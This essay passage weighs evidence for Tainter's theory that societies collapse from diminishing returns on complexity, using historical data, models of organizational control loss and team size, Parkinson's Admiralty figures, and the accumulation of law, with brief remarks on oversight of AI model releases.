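Bardi and colleagues get a curve similar to Tainter's from a simple model that has only resources and an economy, with no separate bureaucracy. Resource depletion alone can therefore produce the curve that Tainter attributes to complexity.

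Bardi and colleagues' real examples have the same weakness. They find a loop when they plot the American whaling industry's output of sperm oil between 1820 and 1880 against the tonnage of its ships, their measure of complexity. But a bigger fleet is not necessarily more complex, and the whalers were running out of whales. Bardi and colleagues say that their results support Tainter, though they add that the models don't describe particular collapses. It would be more accurate to call depletion a competing explanation. They also supply evidence for it, pointing out that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the exhaustion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain, which could help explain why emperors put less silver in their coins.

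### Writing, money and a second period of growth

Data on hundreds of real societies provide a better test of how complexity develops, though not of what people gain from it. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) uses Seshat, a database that records features of past societies century by century. The sample covers 285 polities, from villages to empires, in 30 regions, and runs from the Neolithic to just before each region industrialized.

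An earlier team led by Turchin had condensed 51 variables into nine measures, such as population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. The measures mostly increase together, so a single combined score captures 77% of the variation between polities. Shin and colleagues treated that score as a rough scale of development. They then examined a second score, which captures another 6%. It rises when writing, texts and money develop faster than population and territory, and falls when they develop more slowly.

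As societies develop, the second score on average falls, then rises, then falls again. Societies first grow mainly in size. At what Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, writing, record-keeping and money begin to improve faster than size grows. Past a later point, the Information Threshold, size again grows faster. Japan's Kansai region crossed the Information Threshold between about AD 400 and 500. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's, and its dominant clan had greatly extended the area it controlled.

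This pattern suggests that a new information technology can restore a society's declining returns on complexity. A ruler who relies on memory and messengers can keep track of only so many districts, and beyond that, each new one brings more confusion and less usable revenue. With written records, the same officials can handle more districts. Writing would then be a subsidy in Tainter's sense, until the society outgrew it too. If that is right, AI might do something similar for modern institutions.

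Shin and colleagues don't make this argument about returns, and their data can't confirm it. Seshat records whether a polity had writing or coins, but not what its officials cost or achieved. Some societies may have improved their records because they were already growing richer, or because they had literate neighbours. Shin and colleagues found the thresholds mainly by studying graphs, and they describe the thresholds as porous and the database as still quite small.

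The pattern is also weak in the Americas, where few societies in the sample crossed even the first threshold. Shin and colleagues suspect that the lack of animals able to carry people or heavy loads kept these societies from growing larger. The sample leaves out the Maya, one of Tainter's main cases.

They also suggest that some societies may have collapsed because they never became good enough at processing information, although they have too little data to test this. The idea is almost the opposite of Tainter's theory, since such a society would have failed because it lacked a particular kind of complexity.

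Several explanations can fit a single collapse. Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids beside the Mississippi, had 10,000 to 15,000 inhabitants in the late eleventh century. Some decades later people began to leave, and within fifty years the population had halved. Kemp stresses the rule of a priestly class that sacrificed people at elite funerals. Archaeologists whose work Tainter reviews point to heavy tree-felling, which led to worse floods and left less land to farm. Shin and colleagues place Cahokia just short of the Scale Threshold, and mention the region's chiefdoms as unstable societies whose development may have been mismatched. One could also argue, following Tainter, that the pyramids and priests eventually took more resources than they were worth.

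Nobody has the cost and benefit figures that would settle whether Tainter is right. Studying more societies doesn't easily settle it either because, as Shin and colleagues note, cities, political hierarchy and inequality often develop together.

### Whether older states were likelier to end

If states keep adding complexity and the returns keep falling, older states should be more fragile than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states*, using a method that biologists and engineers use to study how the risk of death or breakdown changes with age. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, they examined 324 premodern states from a 5,000-year period. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it was founded and then levelled off.

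A Resilience article about the study reports that two databases gave similar results. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that age had no effect on an empire's risk of ending, which was the same in its first year as in its hundredth. The newer study's larger sample makes its finding more credible but doesn't identify a cause. Scheffer and colleagues mention increasing complexity as one possible cause, along with environmental damage, growing inequality and extractive institutions. Kemp, a co-author, favours inequality and extraction.

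Another author, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, said that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside a society. Tainter began from the same observation in 1988. A risk of collapse that rises with a state's age fits this observation well, because if outside shocks alone ended states, old and young states should fall about equally often.

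The levelling off of risk after two centuries is harder for Tainter to explain, since a state that keeps adding layers should keep getting weaker. He could reply that fragile states tend to end early, so those that reach their third century would be unusually robust. The average risk could then stay level even while each surviving state grew weaker.

Kemp writes that most states ended without a wider societal collapse. He puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, but that of empires covering more than a million square kilometres at only 155. Large empires may have ended sooner because of the cost of governing at a distance, which would fit Tainter's theory, but their long frontiers and many unwilling subjects could also explain the difference.

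### Whether new ideas cost more to find

In Tainter's theory, a new technique can rescue a society from falling returns. Societies could rely on this less if new techniques became harder to find. In 2010 Tainter, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo examined American patents and found that inventors were working in larger teams and producing fewer patents per person.

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reached a similar conclusion in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided productivity growth by the amount of research, for the whole American economy and for narrower fields such as farming and medicine. Research had increased greatly while growth had not, so each researcher appeared to contribute less. To keep doubling the density of computer chips, for example, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Tainter had suggested in 1988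 that microprocessors might be a field with rising returns.

The result depends partly on measuring progress in percentages. Each doubling of chip density adds as many transistors as all the earlier doublings combined. Researchers may therefore still be adding more transistors per person than their predecessors did, even if each doubling takes more effort.

Another problem, according to Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, is that Bloom and his colleagues inferred the output of ideas from economic growth, which could slow for reasons unrelated to research. Fort and colleagues measured ideas separately, by matching patents to Census Bureau records of American private firms from 1977 to 2021. Spending on research tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same puzzle Bloom described. But the number of patents per dollar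 of research rose.

Patents per dollar did fall among publicly traded firms. But those firms account for a shrinking share of American patents, and their record improves when Fort and colleagues count breakthrough patents or citations by other firms instead of all patents.

Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents change when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in spending went with about 2.6% more patents, and by the mid-2010s it went with about 4.8% more. Both figures are well below 10%, so firms still get fewer patents per dollar as they spend more, but these diminishing returns are less steep than they were in the late 1970s. They then tested in 18 ways whether firms were patenting less for a given research effort, and found a statistically significant long-term decline in only two.

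Patents per inventor can fall while patents per dollar rise, for instance if teams list more people who each do less of the work. The 2010 and 2026 findings are therefore compatible. The later finding weakens the claim that invention has become more expensive but doesn't disprove it. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ones may matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

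Fort and colleagues found that patents were linked to firms' growth at least as strongly in recent years as in the 1970s. Growth slowed after the early 2000s because of factors that affected firms in general. Perhaps ideas now spread less easily between firms, and Fort and colleagues also list regulation and market structure as possible influences on growth. If regulation were responsible, Tainter would be partly right, but for a different reason. Invention would be as productive as ever, but a more complex society would gain less from it. Fort and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

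Mathematics offers a possible test that does not rely on patents or economic growth. One could rank open problems by how often papers mention them, then count how many of the most-mentioned ones mathematicians solve each year, with or without AI.

The kind of solution would matter too. If most of the results were single counterexamples to old conjectures, they might show only that searching took less effort than before, not that proofs had become easier to find.

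If people solve the easiest problems first, as Tainter argues, the famous problems that remain open should be among the hardest, and progress on them should be slow. A sudden rise in the number solved would suggest that a new technique had changed which problems were hard. Such a rise could still fit Tainter's theory as a subsidy, after which returns should fall again as the remaining problems prove harder for the new technique too. Testing this would also require cost figures, because a count of solved problems doesn't measure the return per dollar.

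## Why control weakens as organizations grow

Firms, software teams and government departments are easier to examine than ancient states. Economists and sociologists have proposed several reasons why adding people makes these organizations harder to run. Some of these reasons imply a size beyond which an organization can't usefully grow, while others imply only difficulties that managers can reduce by reorganizing the work.

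### How many pairs need to talk

In a group of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts each pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so a group ten times larger has more than a hundred times as many pairs.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers in the 1960s, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, someone has to divide up the tasks again, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. The newcomers need training only once, so on a long project their work may make up for the lost time, but the extra consulting continues for as long as the team stays large. This consulting is part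 of the coordination cost, the time and resources people spend making their separate work fit together.

Suppose every pair in a team needs an hour a week to keep their work consistent, and everyone works 40 hours. In a team of *n* people, each member spends *n* − 1 hours talking, so the team has *n*(41 − *n*) hours left for everything else. Five people have 180 hours, ten have 310 and twenty have 420. Thirty people have only 330, and forty-one spend all their hours talking.

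In most organizations, most people don't need to consult everyone else. If fifty programmers split into ten teams of five and only the team leaders talk across teams, 145 pairs of people need to talk instead of 1,225, with 100 pairs within the teams and 45 among the leaders. This works only if someone can divide the program so that a change in one team's part rarely affects another's.

People in a large group also have to know whom to ask. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes a law partnership whose members can help one another only if they know who has which expertise and who has time. Everybody in a small firm already knows this, but a larger firm may have to appoint somebody to keep track. A secretary or a sociable bookkeeper could do the job, though.

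### What gets lost between the top and the bottom

A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but it makes information travel further. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson argued that this limits the size of firms. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and control loss as the rest. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote his analysis at length.

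Williamson relied partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and arguments along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites, but participants often believed they had kept everything important. In one case, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from an owl, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

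The other cause is the top executive's limited time. As the organization grows, an executive who is already fully occupied must know less about each part and give it less detailed instructions. Williamson thought control loss would occur even if everyone shared the executive's aims, and would be worse if they didn't.

If a fraction α of what the boss intended survives each step down, the boss's control over the lowest of *n* levels is α^(*n*−1). With five levels there are four steps, so if each step preserves 90%, the workers at the bottom carry out 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of what the boss intended.

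To see how this limits a firm, suppose each manager supervises *s* people. Another level of management then multiplies the number of production workers by *s* but multiplies output by only α*s*, while the wage bill grows roughly as fast as the workforce. In Williamson's model, revenue minus variable cost is approximately

(*P* − *r*)*q*(α*s*)^(*n*−1) − *ws*^*n*/(*s* − *m*)

where *P* is the price of a unit of output, *r* the cost of materials and other non-wage inputs per unit, *q* what each worker would produce under perfect control, and *w* the worker's wage. Managers at each level earn *m* times as much as the people directly below them.

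The table applies the model to an invented firm. Each manager supervises ten people and earns twice what each of them earns. Production workers earn $50,000 and would each produce $100,000 of output, after the cost of materials, if they did exactly what the top intended. Each step down the hierarchy preserves 90% of the intent from the level above.

| Levels | Production workers | Control over them | Value of output | Wages | Profit |
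|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90% | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | $0.3 million |
| 3 | 100 | 81% | $8.1 million | $6.2 million | $1.9 million |
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | $72.9 million | $62.4 million | $10.5 million |
| 5 | 10,000 | 66% | $656 million | $625 million | $31 million |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | $5,905 million | $6,250 million | −$345 million |

The firm should stop at five levels, because with a sixth level its workers would carry out too little of the plan to cover the wage bill.

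However, this limit depends heavily on α. If each step preserved 95% instead of 90%, the most profitable firm would have ten levels and a billion production workers, more than any company could hire. In the model, some limit exists whenever α is below one, but a modest improvement in communication can raise it so high that it no longer matters in practice.

Managers also have to choose how many people each of them supervises, which the table leaves out. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five. A manager with five subordinates can explain things better to each of them, but the message then has to pass through another level. Which arrangement loses less of the message depends on the organization.

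Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that the height of a hierarchy sets no limit on a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and cite a later mathematical refutation. Even if Calvo and Wellisz were right, unpredictable checks would mainly stop people from shirking, and would do much less to help an employee who had misunderstood the instructions.

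Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and suggest that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a completely stable environment. They simulated a boss and a worker who exchange slightly garbled orders and reports. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions, and in the other two it collapsed later. But an earlier version of the model, in which the worker's answers got worse in proportion to the boss's questions, produced no such collapse. The collapse appeared only after they raised an exponent from 1 to 1.2, which made bad questions do disproportionate damage. Bartlett's experiments give some support to this change, but not to the specific value of 1.2. The simulation also includes no one who notices that things are going wrong and starts again from the facts.

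Canback (2003), in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, tested Williamson's ideas on 784 large American manufacturers and found that diseconomies of scale were associated with slower growth and lower profits. Economies of scale, and several factors that moderate the harm, were associated with faster growth and higher profits. The study compared firms with one another rather than following them as they grew, so it is weak evidence about how adding a level of management would affect any one firm.

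Williamson wrote about firms, but his arithmetic would also apply to a chain of oversight institutions. A legislature's intention might pass through a regulator, a standards body and an outside evaluator before it reaches a company's safety team. Nobody has measured α for such a chain. A tester's warning about a model may also be weakened as people pass it up to the person who can delay the release.

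### The best size for a team of specialists

Organizations grow for good reasons, even though growth weakens control. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) uses a model first published in 1992 to weigh the gains from specialization against the costs of coordinating people.

They imagine a product that requires a great many tasks, all of them essential. A team of *n* identical workers divides the tasks equally, so each worker handles a share of 1/*n*. In a larger team each worker has a narrower job, which makes it more worthwhile to become very good at it. General knowledge, *H*, makes the time spent on acquiring these skills more productive. But a larger team also has more disputes, more shirking, more misleading messages and more chances for one person to hold up the rest. Net output per member is

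*y* = *AH*^γ *n*^θ − λ*n*^β

The first term is the benefit of specialization, where *A* is the level of technology. The second is the coordination cost per member, where λ measures how costly coordination is. Becker and Murphy assume that β is larger than θ, so costs eventually rise faster than benefits as the team grows.

The best team size is the one at which an additional member raises the benefit and the cost by the same amount:

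θ*AH*^γ *n*^(θ−1) = βλ*n*^(β−1)

Solving for *n* gives

*n** = (θ*AH*^γ / βλ)^(1/(β−θ))

Since β − θ is positive, *n** rises when λ falls and when *H* rises. Easier coordination and greater knowledge both make larger teams of narrower specialists worthwhile.

When *AH*^γ = 10, θ = ½, β = 1 and λ = 1, net output per member is highest in a team of 25. Specialization produces 50 units per member and coordination uses up 25, leaving 25. In a team of 100, specialization would produce 100 units per member and coordination would use up all of them. If λ falls to ½, the best team size rises to 100. Specialization then produces 100 units per member and coordination uses up 50, leaving 50.

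In this example, coordination becomes easier, yet the team ends up devoting twice as much to it per member. Coordination uses up half of the benefit in both cases, because its share at the best team size is always θ/β. High or rising spending on administrators is therefore not enough to show that an organization has become too complex, and an auditor would have to know what the next specialist would add. This is another reason for caution about Tainter's administrative figures.

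Becker and Murphy support the model mainly with examples. Most paediatricians don't specialize in particular diseases, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to take the child from one specialist to another. Specialists exist for childhood cancers and liver diseases, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% of American physicians by the late twentieth. Becker and Murphy attribute such changes mainly to the growth of knowledge and to cheaper coordination, while Adam Smith had stressed the size of the market. They point out that several English factories made pins in Smith's time. The cost of coordinating a larger factory may explain why these didn't merge and divide the work more finely, though Becker and Murphy admit that the factories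 may instead have made different qualities of pin or sold to different towns.

The model describes the best size for a team, and Becker and Murphy assume that competition pushes real teams close to that size. A regulator has no competitor that would take over its work if it became too large or stayed too small.

### Sending up only the hard problems

In Williamson's model, managers pass every instruction down through every level. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), sets out a different explanation of hierarchy, which Luis Garicano proposed in 2000. Under this explanation, most workers learn to solve only the common problems and ask an expert about the rest, which avoids having to teach everyone everything and saves the experts' time.

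Each worker meets one problem a day, say, and knows enough to solve a fraction *F*(*z*₀) of problems. The worker passes on the remaining 1 − *F*(*z*₀), and each question takes up a fraction *h* of an expert's day, whether or not the expert knows the answer. An expert can therefore support *n*₀ workers only if

*hn*₀(1 − *F*(*z*₀)) ≤ 1

If workers can solve 80% of problems and answering a question takes an expert a tenth of a day, one expert can support 50 workers (1/(0.1 × 0.2)). If the expert can solve a further 15% of problems, the 50 workers and their expert solve 47.5 problems a day, whereas 51 workers without an expert would solve about 41. The last 5% can go to a more knowledgeable expert, who can support 200 workers. The organization becomes a pyramid of 200 workers, four experts and one top expert.

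Four-fifths of the work in this example never reaches a manager, so it can't get distorted on the way up. Under Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's formula, the pyramid could be larger if each question took less time. If questions took half as long, because of better communication technology or perhaps because an AI system had summarized them first, one expert could support 100 workers. If the problems became less familiar and workers could solve only 60% of them, they would ask twice as many questions, and one expert could support only 25 workers. A testing institute may face this problem each time developers release a new kind of model.

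The theory assumes that workers know when a problem is beyond their ability. A junior tester who mistakes a dangerous result for a harmless one will not pass it to the experts, however good they are. An institution could have its experts recheck a sample of the cases juniors settled, but that would use some of the time the hierarchy was meant to save.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report some evidence for the theory. In American law firms, more knowledgeable managers work with more knowledgeable subordinates and lead larger teams, as the theory predicts. When French firms grow, wages at each level change very differently depending on whether the firm adds a new layer of management, which suggests that firms reorganize what people know when they add layers. These studies don't compare the firms with similar firms without a hierarchy, so they don't show how much time a hierarchy saves.

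### Whether officials multiply regardless of the work

C. Northcote Parkinson, whose figures Tainter used, made fun of the assumption in the theories so far that managers are there to get work done. In *Parkinson's Law* (1955), an essay for *The Economist*, he argued that staff grows because officials want subordinates rather than rivals and because they make work for one another. An overworked official who asked for a colleague of equal rank would gain a competitor for promotion, so he asks for two juniors instead. In time each junior gets two assistants, and seven people pass around drafts of a letter that the first official used to write alone.

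Parkinson's main evidence came from the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy.

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

Parkinson concluded that the officials would have multiplied just as fast if there had been no sailors at all. His essay is partly a joke. His formula for staff growth includes the years between an official's appointment and retirement, and he claims the result will always be between 5.17% and 6.56% a year. But people still cite the figures seriously, even though they are weaker than they look.

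Other counts show less growth. According to *Personnel and Admiralty Staff* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, the Admiralty's headquarters staff rose 54%, from 2,072 in August 1914 to 3,195 in October 1927. Hansard's *Staff and Personnel* gives a total of 3,271 for April 1926, so the number fell slightly over the next eighteen months. The Admiralty's whole civilian workforce, including the dockyards, was only 2.5% larger in 1927 than in 1914.

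Parkinson also wrote that the navy had lost two-thirds of its ships, but his table covers only capital ships, the largest warships. A parliamentary committee that counted all ships in commission or reserve found a 36% fall, from 619 to 394, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *British Admiralty* (1928).

The work had also changed. In Hansard (1930), the minister in charge of the navy gave nine reasons for the larger staff, including air, submarine and mine warfare, a new scientific staff, and the manufacture of torpedoes and explosives that contractors used to supply. He also said that the Admiralty had been seriously understaffed in 1914. Russell's *“Bloated” Admiralty*, a newspaper article from 1931, makes the same point. When the First World War began, Britain had to borrow mines from Russia to defend its harbours, and the Admiralty took more than two years to start a convoy system.

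A parliamentary committee thought the Admiralty could cut its staff substantially without harming the navy, but Hansard (1928) reports that the same committee called comparisons between the numbers of officials and sailors misleading. One reason the minister gave in the department's defense was that crews had become more specialized and subdivided, which made them harder to administer. His explanation fits Tainter's view that complexity creates administrative work better than Parkinson's view that officials create it for themselves.

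Staff numbers can also fall. When a member of Parliament asked about Parkinson's law in December 1955, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, R. A. Butler, replied that the non-industrial civil service had shrunk by about 50,000 since October 1951 (Hansard, 1955).

### Why a larger organization may need fewer managers per worker

A better test compares many organizations of the same kind. In *A Formal Theory of Differentiation in Organizations* (1970), the sociologist Peter Blau compared American employment security agencies, the public bodies that handle unemployment benefits and help people find jobs. He concluded that size has two opposite effects on the share of staff who are administrators.

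Larger agencies have more kinds of jobs and more divisions, though they add divisions more and more slowly as they grow. This differentiation creates coordination problems that take up supervisors' time. But the average division is also larger, and one supervisor can handle more people when many of them do similar work. Blau found that the extra coordination work offsets only part of this reduction in supervision, so larger organizations can be more differentiated and still have a smaller share of their staff in administration. Scott and Calhoun's memoir *Peter Michael Blau* (2004) says these two effects explain why studies of size and bureaucracy had given conflicting results.

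Blau presented his findings as deductions from two general laws. Vredevoogd (1972), in *A Formalization of a Theory of Differentiation in Organizations*, rewrote the theory in mathematical notation and found that one of these findings, the fall in the share of managers as an organization grows, doesn't follow from the laws. Blau had shown that the average part of an organization becomes a smaller share of the whole as the organization grows, and then assumed that the same was true of its managers. Vredevoogd constructed an example of an organization that obeys the first law and grows without any fall in the share of managers. Blau observed this fall in his data, but it need not occur everywhere.

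*A model of classical organizational structure* concludes, contrary to Blau, that the administrative share rises with size except during temporary stages of growth. A simple pyramid shows how both can be right. If every manager supervises ten people, 10 workers need one manager, 100 need 11 and 1,000 need 111. The number of managers per hundred workers rises from 10 to 11.1 and then hardly changes. If each manager in the largest organization supervises twelve people instead, the number drops to about 9.

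Blau's findings suggest that differentiation, more than size, makes an organization expensive to administer. An AI regulator would probably need more managers if it added staff in new specialist units than if it added the same number of inspectors to do existing work. However, Blau measured the share of staff in administration, and a small share doesn't guarantee control. A manager with thirty subordinates costs less per subordinate than one with ten, but may know much less about what they are doing.

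### What design can change

Walmart employs about two million people, so large organizations evidently find ways to cope with their size. *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (2005) summarizes research which found that firms of widely different sizes in the same industry are about equally efficient. This is evidence against the idea that most large companies are close to being unable to manage their own administration. It is stronger evidence than survival alone, because a large firm may also survive by using its power over markets or politicians.

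Many large companies split into divisions that make most of their own decisions, while the head office sets budgets and judges results. This means fewer instructions have to travel from the top of the company to the bottom. But one summary reports mixed evidence on whether this makes firms more successful. General Motors, one of the main examples of the divisional form, has had difficulties since at least the 1940s, possibly because its structure was too rigid.

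Standards reduce the need to talk. If two software teams agree exactly what data one will send the other, they don't have to discuss how the sender produces it. But when somebody needs to change the standard, everyone who relies on it has to coordinate at once.

Prices can reduce the need for communication even further. A dress manufacturer can buy cut cloth without knowing how the supplier organizes its workshop. Becker and Murphy credit Friedrich Hayek with the insight that prices let people use knowledge that no single person has. Oversight institutions can make less use of prices, because there is no market price from which a regulator could learn how much a test had improved safety.

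Information technology makes messages cheaper to send and experts easier to reach, which lowers λ in Becker and Murphy's model and *h* in Garicano's.

With these methods, managers can avoid most of the limits. The number of pairs sets a firm ceiling only where everyone's work depends on everyone else's. Becker and Murphy's model has no fixed ceiling, because the best team size rises as coordination gets easier. In Garicano's theory, each expert can support only a limited number of workers, but the organization can add more experts or another layer. Control loss sets a limit in any chain where each level must pass on the whole plan and always loses some of it. But organizations can shorten the chain or check the work at the bottom directly against what the top intended.

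The hardest limit to remove is the time of a single person who has to understand everything. A government can hire more specialists and divide the examination of a new AI model among them. But if one official must understand all their findings together before approving the model's release, that official's time still limits how much the government can examine properly.

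## How laws and regulations accumulate

Nobody can reorganize a country's law the way managers can reorganize a firm that has become too complicated, because legislatures, agencies and courts each add to it separately. They usually add rules faster than they remove them. Ruhl and Ruhl, a law professor and an engineer, used Tainter's theory to explain this accumulation. They argued that law in modern states solves problems at first but eventually creates many of the problems that new laws then have to solve.

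### A cycle in five steps

Their cycle runs as follows:

1. Society responds to a problem with a new law, agency, court precedent or programme.
2. The new measure helps some people and costs others.
3. As measures pile up, each person ends up with a more unusual mix of gains and losses, so people divide into more groups with fewer members in common.
4. The gap widens between people who mostly gain and people who mostly lose, and this inequality creates new problems.
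5. Society responds with more law, and needs a larger dose than before because the returns have fallen.

Ruhl and Ruhl's best example is Superfund, the 1980 federal law that made landowners liable for cleaning up polluted sites. Developers avoided old industrial land in cities because they feared having to pay for the cleanup. Campaigners pointed out that poor and minority neighbourhoods were left with the abandoned sites, known as brownfields, and the federal government and many states set up new programmes to get the sites redeveloped. Ruhl and Ruhl thought lawmakers might have needed fewer laws if they had treated the problem as a fault in Superfund. They go too far in claiming that brownfields did not exist before Superfund. Factories had been closing and leaving polluted land behind for decades, and the law made that land harder to sell.

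Good evidence supports the first step. In 1904 a Tennessee court found that a copper smelter was damaging nearby farms but refused to restrict it. Georgia then sued over the same smelter, and in 1907 the Supreme Court limited its pollution. Congress mostly funded research and planning in the 1960s and passed much stricter laws in the 1970s. Some of these laws worked very well. Between 1983 and 1992, carbon monoxide from American vehicles fell by 37% even though people drove 34% more.

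Ruhl and Ruhl also offer some evidence of falling returns. Regulators began with factory chimneys and waste pipes, which were easy to find and control. By the 1990s they faced millions of cars, and rain that washed pollutants off streets and farms. Such diffuse sources accounted for 65% of the contamination in polluted rivers. This fits Tainter's view that people use the cheap solutions first, but the percentage partly reflects the earlier success, because cleaning up the pipes raises the farms' share even if the farms pollute no more than before.

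The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of clean-air law exceeded its costs by $6 trillion. Ruhl and Ruhl replied, correctly, that a large total benefit doesn't show that the next rule is worth having. But one of their main examples of a harmful new rule was the requirement to sell electric cars, which at the time used lead batteries and often ran on electricity from fossil fuels. New techniques have since changed the return on that rule, because carmakers have switched to lithium batteries and American power stations burn much less coal.

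For the second step, Ruhl and Ruhl cite research that found pollution rules burdened small companies more than large ones. They mostly assert the third and fourth steps. They mention the hundreds of environmental and property-rights groups, the decline of bowling leagues and the widening gap in American incomes, but they don't show that law caused any of these. American incomes became much more equal in the 1940s, when the federal government was growing quickly, which is the opposite of what the cycle predicts.

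Ruhl and Ruhl presented their final claim as a guess, writing that they "suspect" any society will collapse if its law becomes significantly more complex than that of developed countries in the 1990s. Those countries have since added a great deal of law and none has collapsed, although Ruhl and Ruhl never said how much would be too much.

### What "make less law" would mean

Their main advice was to "make less law", which they distinguished from mass deregulation. They said lawmakers should leave some problems to other institutions, such as mediation, and should choose the kind of law that adds least to the existing legal structure. For example, a United States law required companies to report their releases of toxic chemicals but not to cut them. Between 1987 and 1993, reported releases into the air fell from 2.7 billion to 1.7 billion pounds, and those into surface water fell by about half,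 though other laws and the industry's own programme may have contributed.

Ruhl and Ruhl also advised lawmakers to keep the number of winners and losers small and the gap between them narrow. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't ensure this, because each rule can bring a large net gain while the same people bear the costs every time.

Another recommendation was to move power from Washington to the states, which could easily backfire. A company that operates nationwide might have to follow fifty sets of rules instead of one, and the country would have more kinds of rules and more agencies to apply them.

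### Why rules are easier to add than to remove

Politicians can claim credit for a new law the day it passes, but they get less credit for hiring the staff to apply it, because voters can rarely tell who was responsible when an agency improves. *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, 2024) argues that politicians therefore have strong reasons to produce policies and weak reasons to pay for administering them. Regulation is especially tempting because companies bear most of its cost, so it hardly affects the government's budget.

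*From Weber to Kafka* (2021), by the economists Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, models this incentive. Voters in the model want to know which politicians are competent reformers. When the bureaucracy is efficient, the effects of a bad law soon become visible, so an incompetent politician does better not to pass one. When the bureaucracy is slow, voters have to judge the politician before they can see the law's effects, and passing almost any law makes a politician look competent. The extra laws slow the bureaucracy further, which makes it safer for politicians to pass more bad laws. Political instability can push a country into this cycle, and the country can get stuck in it.

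Gratton and colleagues found this pattern in Italy. After the party system broke down in the early 1990s, parliament passed more poor-quality laws and the bureaucracy became less efficient. The timing fits the model, but Italy was also holding major corruption trials and adapting to new European rules in those years, and either could have affected both its laws and its officials.

Interest groups also help rules last. Suppose a rule earns one company $10 million a year and costs each of ten million customers $2. The customers lose twice as much as the company gains, but only the company has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article against most new technology laws, Dickinson uses this reasoning to argue that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them. Large companies can also bear compliance costs that drive out smaller rivals.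 When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

The same reasoning can also explain opposition to regulation, however. A pollution rule may bring small benefits to millions of people and large costs to a few factories, whose owners will lobby to weaken it. Pressure from interest groups is therefore a better explanation of which rules survive than of why the total keeps growing.

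Nobody can foresee all the ways rules will interact. A thousand rules make 499,500 pairs. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but a legislator who adds one more rule can't check every pair. Removing a rule is also uncertain, because other rules may have come to depend on it. Repeal may not undo a rule's effects either. Ruhl and Ruhl give the example of Prohibition, which strengthened organized crime in ways that its repeal in 1933 could not reverse.

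Procedure also makes old rules hard to repeal. American agencies generally have to follow the same formal process to repeal a regulation as to make one, and lawmakers and courts have slowed that process over the years. Dickinson describes how agencies now often avoid it by issuing informal guidance instead. The old rule stays in force, and companies have to read the guidance as well.

Dickinson would rather let courts apply existing law on fraud, contracts and injury to new technologies, including AI. He notes that members of Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in a single two-year term, though bills add to the law only if they pass. His approach would mean fewer statutes but would still add to the law, because judges would create new precedents. Ruhl and Ruhl count new precedents as one of the ways the cycle begins.

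Even removing a prohibition can add rules. In *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap*, Adam, Hurka and colleagues point out that governments that legalize prostitution then regulate it like other industries, and those that decriminalize abortion set detailed conditions for it.

### More policies than officials can apply

Adam and colleagues describe a trap for democratic governments. A government that ignores what voters want loses legitimacy, but one that responds with policy after policy gradually overloads the officials who have to carry them out. Public debate suffers too, because television discussions can't cover so much detail and turn to political tactics instead. As policies accumulate, their marginal return also becomes harder to measure. When twenty policies affect the same river, researchers struggle to tell what the twentieth achieved, or whether it works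 only in combination with the third.

Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues report that the average number of environmental policies in rich democracies quadrupled between the 1980s and the 2010s, while the number of social policies doubled. They measure this growth with a grid in which each column is a problem, such as lead in petrol, and each row is a way of dealing with it, such as a ban or a tax. The grid for environmental policy has 650 boxes, and Portugal had filled 2% of them in 1976 and 33% in 2018. The grid is a better guide to complexity than a page count because it records different kinds of policy, but it gives a weak ban and a strict one the same weight.

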